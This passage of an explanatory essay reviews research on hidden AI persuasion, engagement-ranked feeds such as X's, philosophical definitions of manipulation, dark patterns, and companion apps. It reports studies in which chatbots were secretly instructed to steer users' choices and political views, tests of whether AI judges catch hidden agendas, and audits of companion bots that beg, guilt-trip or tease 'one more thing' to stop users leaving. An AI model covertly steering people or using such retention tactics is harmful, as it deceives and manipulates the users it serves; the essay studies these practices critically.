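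In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either steering agent. For the neutral agent, the paper gives 35.8 per cent in one place and 28.3 per cent in another. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42 per cent with the steering agents and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one.

The psychological tactics made hardly any difference to these results. But a model instructed to steer people covertly can think of tactics for itself, so this is really a comparison of supplied tactics with improvised ones, and it doesn't establish that hidden intent does the damage while the mechanism scarcely matters. The experiment also had no agent that pursued the same objective openly, so it shows that agents with a hidden objective can steer people, but not how much of the effect depends on hiding it.

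The supplied tactics had one clear drawback. The researchers didn't ask participants about hidden motives, but in the financial scenarios 28.9 per cent mentioned them after talking to the agent with supplied tactics, compared with 13.2 per cent after talking to the agent without them. Even so, large majorities described both steering agents as helpful.

### Eight weeks of quiet arguments about basic income

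These experiments all gave people a task and measured the result within minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a slanted chatbot in more ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight weeks.

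The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against 1,422 people's existing views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to argue briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. They chose the topic to make persuasion easier, since few people have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs or money. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end 632 of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued plainly against their view.

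Eight weeks of stealth promotion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a five-point scale, these shifts are about a twentieth of a point and half a point. The researchers estimate that if the proposal for a payment of $1,500 a month had been on a ballot, the overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. They estimate a shift of 1 point for the stealth campaign, which is not reliably different from zero.

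Much of this gap arose because many people in the stealth group never encountered basic income, not because the promotion was secret. Everyone who had an overt conversation encountered the topic, but the chatbot found an opportunity to mention it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations with the stealth group. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group had still not encountered it. The researchers then added a daily economics story and suggested topics of conversation for all participants, but by the end only 60 per cent of the stealth group had encountered basic income.

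The overt chat also delivered far more argument. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 212 words in the overt chat, compared with 54 in a stealth conversation. The researchers also asked for people's views immediately after the overt chat, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last encountered the topic weeks earlier. The tenfold difference therefore may not be due to secrecy alone.

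Velez and colleagues tried to adjust for the people the stealth campaign never reached. They estimate that it moved those who heard the chatbot's side by 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the overt effect. So lack of exposure can't fully explain why the stealth campaign had a smaller effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about household bills may be a weak argument.

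An earlier test on the same service comes closer to separating the effect of secrecy from the effect of delivery. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably, while for others it gave a balanced view. The favourable slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and by 0.101 three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the stealth campaign. The topic was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hidden slant can work reasonably well when people are already discussing the subject.

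Participants noticed the stealth campaign to some extent. Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, they agreed slightly more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They trusted and used the service just as much, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These ratings don't show how many people realized that the topic was basic income. The consent form had also told all participants that they might encounter persuasive material, a warning ordinary chatbot users wouldn't get.

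### Why a chatbot can sell books more easily than policies

In both studies, the more restrained chatbot persuaded people less and was noticed less, by roughly the same proportion. The ordinary persuasive bookseller raised the share of sponsored choices 41 percentage points above chance, and the concealed one raised it 21. Detection also fell by about half, from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent. In the political study, both the overt conversation and the stealth campaign changed people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them about four times as much as they changed people's views, measured in standard deviations.

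These ratios are rough. The concealed bookseller was tested in a second experiment, two weeks after the first, and the stealth campaign's effects were so small that the ratio could be well off. Still, the ratios suggest that hiding wasn't worth it for the persuader, since people noticed less mainly because the chatbot was doing less to influence them. A sponsor who cared only about this week's sales would do better to let the chatbot push the product. Subtlety makes sense for a company that would lose customers or face regulators if people found out, and even the mild campaign for and against basic income put some users off.

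The studies differ so much in the size of their effects mainly because a chatbot gets more chances to influence what people buy than what they think about politics. Every participant in the book experiment had come to choose a book, so each recommendation was a chance to promote one. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about a given policy. On the service Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the more general point that a persuasive system has more trouble getting people's attention than persuading them once it has it.

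Participants in the two studies also differed in how settled their opinions were. Most participants in the political study already had a view of basic income, and the chatbot argued against it. Someone looking for a novel usually has no opinion of the five titles on the screen and has to pick one in the next few minutes, so the chatbot can give them a preference without having to change an existing one.

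This suggests that hidden promotion will work best where people ask for a recommendation, know little about the options and act on the answer immediately. Choosing a hotel fits that description, and choosing an insurance policy may too, although a result about cheap eBooks may not carry over to a large purchase. Political questions can also fit. A voter who asks a chatbot how to vote on an obscure local measure gives it an opportunity to persuade, much as people on r/ChangeMyView did by inviting counterarguments. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which requests for voting recommendations made up only about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. Neither study measured how a hidden slant would affect the people who make such requests.

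### Whether anyone else could catch it

If users mostly miss hidden promotion, an outside auditor might catch it. Srivastav and colleagues tested whether AI models could do this by reading individual replies. Half of the replies they produced contained one of ten kinds of hidden agenda, such as promoting a product, favouring a political side or claiming false expertise. They made the test easy by keeping each agenda fairly obvious and within a single reply.

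The AI judges did well when given a description of the particular agenda. GPT-4.1 then missed 12 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of innocent replies. Without a description, it made both kinds of error about 20 per cent of the time. Other models leaned more towards one kind of error. OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the agendas, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the innocent replies. The more recent GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more real cases.

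Even the better results would be hard to use if hidden promotion were rare. Suppose 100 replies in every 10,000 contain it. A judge with GPT-4.1's error rates in the easier test would catch 88 of them but also flag 990 of the 9,900 innocent replies, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Even if the judge wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of innocent replies, about half of its flags would be wrong.

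An auditor can, however, look for patterns across many replies. Velez and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watching for answers that become more political. The same method could expose a sponsor whose book the chatbot recommends to nearly everyone. It works less well when the chatbot adapts its answers to each user, because the auditor then has to imitate many different users.

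An auditor also can't tell from such a pattern what caused it. The book might appear so often because reviewers praised it and the model learned from their reviews. Some participants in the advertising study assumed roughly this about the brands they saw. To find out whether someone paid for the recommendation, an auditor would need to see the chatbot's instructions or the company's contracts.

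## Feeds whose workings users cannot see

Users of a social media feed know roughly whose interest it serves, since the platform makes no secret of wanting people to stay, but they can't see how the feed influences them. Even the platform's engineers may not know why one post ranked above another. An auditor who suspects that someone paid for a chatbot's recommendation can ask to see the contract, but no such contract exists for most of what appears in a feed.

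### How a feed puts posts in order

X is the easiest platform to describe, because in August 2026 it published the code behind its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to that code, follows a request through the system. When a user opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model estimates the probability of about sixty actions the user might take, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. After some adjustments, the top 50 posts go through a final check that removes a few, and 35 reach the screen.

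The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) reports that most platforms' scores consist mainly of a weighted sum like this. The reason is commercial. According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), experiments consistently find that people whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement spend more time on the platform, and are more likely to keep using it, than people who see posts in chronological order.

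The order of posts in a feed can depend on how much weight the feed gives to likes and replies. For example, a model might predict that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking Post A, a photograph of a bookshop's new window display, and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For Post B, a remark that nobody under thirty reads books any more, it predicts a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A comes first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B comes first. B comes first whenever a reply counts more than three times as much as a like.

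X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. Social Media Today lists the published weights, which are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Some weights are negative, including −31 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. The table applies these weights to the two posts.

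| Rule | Post A | Post B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| Like 1, reply 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | B |
| X's weights: like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | B |
| X's weights, if the user and A's author follow each other | 0.25 | 0.17 | A |
| X's weights, if the user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting B | 0.10 | −0.06 | A |

The user sees only that one post is above the other. They can't tell which row of the table they are in, or that a small change in a number they don't know about would have reversed the order. The sum is also the same whether the user is likely to reply "how true" or "what rubbish".

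### What stays hidden when the code is public

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. Companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the expertise to read code, and machine-learning systems can be so complex that even the people who run them cannot follow them. Publishing a system's code addresses the secrecy but not the other two sources.

X has made public much of how its feed works. It released an earlier version of the code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported, and Elon Musk promised to update it every four weeks. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the August release was 10 to 15 times larger and added the weights. People who post often can also download a file showing whether X has attached any labels to their account or posts. This helps authors who wonder why few people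 see their posts, but readers can't use it to find out why a particular post reached them.

One respectable reason for platforms to keep their ranking rules secret is that people who know the rules will exploit them. Social Media Today used X's published weights to advise brands to write posts that people will share. Published weights can also go out of date. When X, then called Twitter, first released its ranking code, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms often change their weights and that Twitter had already changed the file once.

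Users who lack expertise can still misunderstand a feed after its code is published. After the August release, people divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like a post, and the formula never counts the reports or likes the post already has. The guide's author used AI to get through the code, which suggests that an ordinary user would struggle to understand it unaided.

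Complexity is the hardest obstacle to remove. Anyone can now look up the weight on a reply, but the 3 per cent chance that this user will reply to post B comes from a model trained on past behaviour, and the code doesn't explain that estimate. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that X has not released the training data or the final model, so it is doubtful how much the code can show about whose posts the feed favours. Even engineers with access to the model might not understand much more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that designers don't fully understand how such models behave, and that the models may use strategies nobody has recognised.

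Users are in much the same position whether a company keeps its feed's weights secret or runs a model nobody can explain, but the complaints differ. With secret weights, the company conceals something it knows. If nobody can explain the model, the company may conceal nothing, but its choice to influence millions of people by means it can't vouch for is closer to recklessness than to deceit.

### Whether a system can manipulate when nobody intends it

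Suppose X's engineers gave replies a high weight because they wanted lively conversation, and the feed filled up with posts that make people angry. Many philosophers would hesitate to call this manipulation. Marcia Baron, for example, holds that manipulators must intend to get someone to do something, even if they don't think of it as manipulating. The engineers intended to encourage conversation, and on most views the software had no intentions.

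Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson address this problem in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). In a shorter version, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows Americans of all political persuasions far-right videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are appalled but can't look away, so both keep watching and clicking. The appalled viewers seem to be victims of manipulation, yet the engineer had no idea this would happen.

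One response is that calling algorithms manipulative is loose talk, like saying that a washing machine has decided to stop working. Such talk may still be useful, because it prompts people to ask who is responsible for the harm. Pepp and her co-authors take this response seriously but prefer to define manipulation by the kind of influence it is, leaving out the influencer's state of mind. They build on definitions such as Barnhill's version of the trickery account, which describes what manipulation does to people's beliefs, desires and emotions, and an algorithm can have that effect without intending anything.

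### The mud on the pavement

The obvious objection is that this turns any harmful influence into manipulation. Pepp and her co-authors raise it with the case of Daniel, who has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. He sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and is suddenly desperate for a drink. The stranger has directly given him a desire he would be better off without, but hasn't manipulated him. Similarly, Jane, who is superstitious, mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement and anxiously steps around it, but the mud hasn't manipulated her.

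They reply by adding a condition. A feature or behaviour manipulates people only if its tendency to influence them in the relevant way is part of the reason it is there. The mud looks like a crack, but not because cracks frighten Jane, and the stranger's face has nothing to do with Daniel. By contrast, the Instagram algorithm shows the videos partly because they tend to keep people watching more than they would have chosen to on reflection. The condition also covers people who manipulate without realising it. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, Joan gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her, without consciously wanting to make them feel guilty. But such presents do make neglectful relatives feel guilty, and that is plausibly part of why she gives them.

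X's feed is a good test of the condition because its software sometimes lifts a little-seen post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place to measure how people react. If one of these posts draws a recovering gambler back to betting, the effect is harmful and the user can't see how it came about. But it is an accident, much like Daniel's stranger, because the post wasn't shown for any tendency to tempt gamblers. It stops being an accident if the system then learns that such posts keep gamblers clicking and shows them more of these posts.

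This answer deals with the mud example, but it leaves unclear what explains a post's position. X's software ranks post B highly because the user will probably reply, and the post's score is the same whether the reply comes from bad temper or careful thought. Pepp and her co-authors answer that the likelihood of a click or reply is itself explained by how the post affects people's attitudes. That seems right for a user who replies in a rage, but not for a librarian who replies because she has borrowing figures for readers under thirty. The same post, ranked by the same weights, would then manipulate one reader and not the other, just as the same lie can deceive one person and not another. This means that nobody can call a feed manipulative just from reading its code.

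The revised definition is also still broad. A thriller writer may end every chapter on a cliffhanger to keep people reading past their bedtime, even though some of them would rather have gone to sleep. This arguably counts as manipulation under the definition. People who buy thrillers may want to be kept up, as a magician's audience wants to be fooled, but that would excuse the cliffhanger without changing whether it is manipulation.

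Pepp and her co-authors think the most promising approach is to ask which concept would be most useful, so they worry less about matching ordinary usage. It makes sense to look for features that persist because they influence people badly, since these will keep doing so until somebody stops them. Trying to prevent every chance resemblance that upsets someone would be hopeless. Regulators also wouldn't have to prove what an engineer was thinking. These are good reasons for a regulator to adopt the definition, but weaker reasons to think that an algorithm has wronged anybody, and Pepp and her co-authors place the duty to take precautions on the companies.

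### Purposes without intentions

Klenk reaches a similar conclusion by looking at function. A subscription that is hard to cancel, for example, has the function of keeping people subscribed, whether or not anyone intended a particular effect on a particular person. He cites Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said the company's founders knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Klenk notes that even with such an admission, the connection between anyone's intention and the influence on an individual user is tenuous.

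The two accounts differ over feeds that do no harm. Pepp and her co-authors count influence as manipulative only if it is of a bad kind. On Klenk's indifference view, a system is manipulative if it pursues engagement without selecting posts for the reasons they reveal, so a feed could be manipulative even when it puts the photograph of the bookshop window first. That verdict seems harsh, but it draws attention to a risk the other account can miss. A feed that serves its users well today may do so only by luck, because if quarrels come to hold their attention longer than photographs, the same rule will show them quarrels.

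Carroll and colleagues break manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and describe what it would take to measure each, but they don't settle on a definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. A feed that is rewarded for replies has an incentive to make people angry, although it may never do so, for instance because it has too little data. A system has intent, in their sense, if it does something like planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. They stress that they make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible for what it does.

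A system is more covert the less people are aware of how it is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, for much the same reasons as Susser and colleagues. Harm is the most contentious of the four, because it requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. A feed could be compared with a chronological feed, a rival platform, or no social media at all. If someone would have drifted towards an extreme view anyway, it is unclear whether a feed that slowed the drift has harmed them.

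Without intent, the definition would be too broad even if it kept the other three conditions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that does something covert, harmful and rewarding while trying out behaviour at random, as with the post that tempted the gambler. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software that orders maths exercises to help a student learn the most would then count as manipulation. Such software is meant to change what the student believes, and the student may well have asked for it.

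X's ranking model probably doesn't have intent in this sense. The published version scores each candidate post separately by predicting what the user will do with it. It doesn't appear to encourage a taste for quarrels now in order to increase engagement next month. Carroll and colleagues warn that systems trained to maximise engagement over long periods could do that, because they can shift a person's tastes gradually. Platforms were considering such systems partly to reduce clickbait, which does well when a system optimises only for the next click.

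The planning may also happen outside the model. Engineers retrain it, adjust the weights and keep the versions that do best for the company. Carroll and colleagues point out that this cycle can favour manipulative strategies even if each model plans only one step ahead. The company certainly intends people to come back. It may not intend to make them angry, but it keeps whatever brings them back. Baron's requirement seems much easier for the company to meet than for the software, especially as she thinks manipulators can be reckless about their methods.

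### Small effects on many people

A feed may barely affect any one person and still change what a population does. Adam Pham, Alan Rubel and Clinton Castro, in another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, call this emergent manipulation when someone brings it about on purpose. Their main example is a 2010 campaign in Trinidad and Tobago. Cambridge Analytica, working for a party with mostly Indo-Caribbean support, promoted a youth movement called "Do So!" that made a show of refusing to vote. The firm expected young Afro-Caribbean people not to vote, and their Indo-Caribbean peers to join the movement but still vote as their parents told them.

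The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, later boasted that this produced a gap of about 40 per cent in youth turnout and swung the election by about 6 per cent. He was known for exaggerating, so the figures are weak evidence. The campaign didn't single out individuals or have to overpower anyone's judgement, and it needed to change the behaviour of only a few of the many people it reached. A voter who saw the slogan and shrugged would have no complaint on their own behalf, but might still object to its effect on the election.

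Pham, Rubel and Castro adapt Klenk's definition to groups, but the manipulator must still aim to get the group to do something. Cambridge Analytica had such an aim. A feed that shifted opinion as a side effect of maximising replies would not, so their account doesn't solve the problem of unintended influence. Elsewhere in the collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt extend the idea to feeds, and argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from many people's actions and can't be traced to any individual's intentions. Either way, it would be a mistake to dismiss an effect of a few percentage points just because hardly anyone would notice it in themselves.

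### Whether feeds give people what they want

Platforms can defend ranking by engagement on the theory that clicks reveal what people want better than surveys do. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested how well X's feed matched what people said they valued. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, surveyed them on 19 values such as tolerance and dominance, and collected their feeds with a browser extension.

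Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Epstein and colleagues trace the conflict to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to give them more weight than more common actions. This creates a loop in which people argue with infuriating posts and are then shown more of them. The loop was stronger for Democrats, for reasons that Epstein says are unclear. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations, but the published weights make the one based on replies plausible.

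X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said publicly that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. In July 2026 X increased the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts, which Bier says cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called the increase fifteenfold, but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes it fourfold.

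Bier's account matters for the argument about intention. The anger may have started as a side effect that nobody wanted, but once X knew about it, leaving the weights alone meant choosing to let the feed anger people. The company was then in the same position as a developer who discovers a slant in its chatbot. The remedy was also hidden from users, so those who found their feeds calmer in August did not know why, just as they had not known why the feeds had made them furious.

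Other research finds a gap between what feeds show and what people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and software reordered the posts accordingly. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, though some correlation would be expected if clicks and stated values measured the same preference. A separate audit compared Twitter's algorithm with a chronological feed and found that users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Ranking by stated preference instead produced less anger and less hostility towards the other side, but it may have strengthened echo chambers.

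What people say they want is not always a better guide than what they click on. Someone may claim to want poetry because saying so sounds good, yet be content with football gossip. But if people regret what they clicked on, the platform can't use their clicks as evidence that it served them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They admit that platforms have an obvious conflict of interest in acting on the answers.

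### What happens when someone changes the feed

The most notorious feed experiment is one Facebook published in 2014. For a week in 2012, its researchers reduced the number of positive posts in some users' feeds and the number of negative posts in others'. Nearly 700,000 people took part without knowing it. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, and likewise for negative posts. The difference was about one word in a thousand, and the experiment measured what people wrote, which may not match how they felt.

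The study was criticized mostly because Facebook had experimented on people without their consent. The philosopher Alexander Fischer adds that the company had mixed motives for publishing, since it wants advertisers to believe that its feed can influence people and users to believe that it can't. The reaction was selective, because Facebook's ordinary ranking also determined how many cheerful posts people saw, and users knew no more about that than about the experiment. The experiment did differ in aiming directly at people's emotions. But the objection that a company secretly changed what people saw, and so changed their mood, also applies to ordinary ranking, possibly with more force because ranking never stops.

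Researchers later found a way to experiment on feeds with volunteers and without a platform's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2025 on 1,256 users of X who installed a browser extension during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, software identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and moved them up in some people's feeds and down in others'. People who saw less of this material grew warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more grew colder, in each case by about two points on a 100-point scale. The shifts were small, but they came from ten days of reordering posts, and they suggest that a feed's ranking can affect how people feel about one another even if they have chosen whom to follow.

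Neither experiment measured the effects of a platform's own algorithm, because the researchers altered the feeds to test a particular kind of post. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

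Switching on the feed's algorithm increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Their party allegiance didn't detectably change. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by activists, and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets.

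The trial doesn't show whether anyone intended this effect. Conservative activists may have written posts that drew more replies, or someone at the company may have adjusted the ranking in their favour, which would be a hidden intent like the one behind Grok's remarks about South Africa. Users would have seen the same posts either way. The trial also dates from 2023, and X has since rebuilt its ranking around a model derived from Grok, so the direction and size of the effect may have changed.

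Switching off X's algorithm had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers also switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. The findings from X suggest that the algorithm had already influenced users and that switching it off didn't reverse that influence. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial may differ from those who hadn't.

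According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, the effect lasted because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The algorithm therefore still influences someone who returns to the chronological feed, because, as Gauthier and colleagues found, it helped determine which accounts they follow. That person has good reason to think the influence has ended, since they see posts only from accounts they chose, in an order anyone could understand.

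## Interfaces that steer choices

To leave an algorithmic feed, users have to find the setting that turns it off, and the company decides where to put that setting. In 2010 the British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for designs that trick people into doing things they didn't mean to do, such as buying insurance along with another purchase. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found at least one dark pattern in 95 per cent of popular mobile apps, with an average of seven per app.

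### What a dark pattern hides

Some dark patterns hide a fact about the deal. A shop may reveal its delivery fee only on the last screen, after the customer has typed in an address and a card number, or it may tick the box for an extended warranty in advance, hoping the customer won't notice. Other dark patterns hide an option. A subscription may take one click to start, but the link for cancelling it is four menus down, under a heading like "Membership benefits". In all these cases the company's aim is easy to guess, but the user doesn't know a fact about the deal or where to find an option.

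Other dark patterns let the user see who is asking, what they want and how the pressure works. When a shop offers a discount in return for an email address, the button for refusing may read "No, I like paying full price", a tactic designers call confirmshaming. An app may ask for permission to send notifications every time it opens, offering "Yes" and "Not now" but never "No".

These are the interface's versions of the guilt trip and the nagging teenager, and they raise the same problem for the covertness thesis. They also raise a problem for anyone who thinks that secrecy is all that makes such influence wrong, even if they don't care what counts as manipulation. Users seem to have a legitimate complaint about an app that asks for the same permission forty times, even though it conceals nothing. Each request takes a moment, and if the app never accepts a refusal, refusing takes more time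 than agreeing. The shaming button takes less time, but it makes people who want to refuse click on a statement they don't believe.

A buried cancellation link is wrong for more reasons than its secrecy. If a friend sends you the link and the company then makes you confirm six times that you want to cancel, nothing is hidden from you anymore, but the company is still wasting your time on purpose.

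*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviews 20 papers on the subject, along with laws and regulatory documents, and finds related ideas but no shared definition. Three of the six attributes it identifies involve concealment: steering people covertly, giving them false beliefs, and hiding or delaying information. The others are making some options harder to choose than others, removing options, and treating one group of users worse than another. A company can do all three openly. Brignull now prefers the name "deceptive patterns", which fits the late fee better than the shaming button.

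### Testing mild and aggressive designs

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) measured how well such designs work in two large experiments on representative samples of Americans. In the first, participants answered questions about privacy, and then the researchers told them they had been signed up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and later charge a monthly fee. Participants had no reason to think the offer was fake.

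On the neutral screen, people could click "Accept" or "Decline". The mild design offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". To refuse, people had to choose "Other options", select "I do not want to protect my data or credit history" and then give a reason. The aggressive design added pages about identity theft that people couldn't leave for ten seconds, and then a confusing question in which "No, cancel" meant keeping the plan.

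With the neutral design, 11.3 per cent of people accepted the plan, compared with 25.8 per cent with the mild design and 41.9 per cent with the aggressive one. If the designs only pushed people towards accepting, more than half of those who accepted under the mild design, and nearly three-quarters under the aggressive one, would have refused on the neutral screen. A higher monthly fee made no real difference to people who saw dark patterns, which suggests that the designs got people to accept without weighing the plan's value much, rather than by making it look like better value.

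People who saw the aggressive design reported a worse mood afterwards than those who saw the neutral screen, but people who saw the mild design did not. The mild design achieved nearly half of the aggressive design's extra sign-ups without worsening people's mood, so a company that hopes to keep its customers would presumably choose it. Customers' irritation therefore seems to deter companies only from the crudest designs. The mild design also worked better on less educated people.

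People may have noticed the mild design, since every word of it was on the screen and people can notice a loaded question without getting angry about it. The first experiment also combined several tactics in each design, so its results don't show which tactics caused the effect.

The second experiment compared tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it harder to refuse worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well, and messages telling people to act now didn't work. This supports a modest version of the worry about secrecy. Open pressure can be objectionable, but in this experiment concealment and confusion got more people to buy something they didn't want.

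Dark patterns can work even on people who are on their guard. Strahilevitz and three colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. They built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video streaming site and told participants to protect their privacy as much as they could. Several of the patterns still worked, and so did nagging by itself. These participants knew what they wanted and had reason to look carefully, so the result is evidence against relying on vigilance. The effect of nagging also shows that open pressure can change what people do.

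### When the interface talks

In a chat app, the conversation is most of the interface, and saying goodbye works partly like a close button. The company can tell from a farewell exactly when a user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found farewells in about 12 to 23 per cent of them. The share could exceed half in the longest conversations.

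De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, respond when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used one. The paper's abstract calls the goodbye messages "real farewells", although no human user was saying goodbye.

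The audit doesn't establish why the apps behave like this. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that it depends on whether an app's makers aim at wellness or at keeping users. But on three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and on Character.ai users create the characters. A possessive character may beg people to stay because its creator wrote it that way, and some users may have chosen it for that reason. The company has less of an excuse if it knows the begging keeps people online and promotes the characters that do it.

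To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 participants chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how much they would want to stop using such an app.

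| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
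| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased up to fourteenfold. The absolute increase was small, since people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing afterwards and even the most effective tactic held people for only about a minute and a half. But these people had already said they were leaving. Among 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go, and many stayed to reply politely, including one who reassured the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

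Curiosity and anger, rather than guilt or enjoyment, explained why people kept writing. The begging reply seems designed to make people feel guilty, but it only annoyed some of them. That may be because they had known Jessie for just 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year might well feel guilty about leaving, and this experiment can't rule that out.

The begging is open pressure because its purpose and method are both obvious. The curiosity hook hides what the "one more thing" is and whether it exists. It kept people longest, and it made them no more inclined to leave the app than a neutral goodbye did. This result resembles that of the mild design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, and De Freitas and colleagues conclude that such tactics may escape scrutiny.

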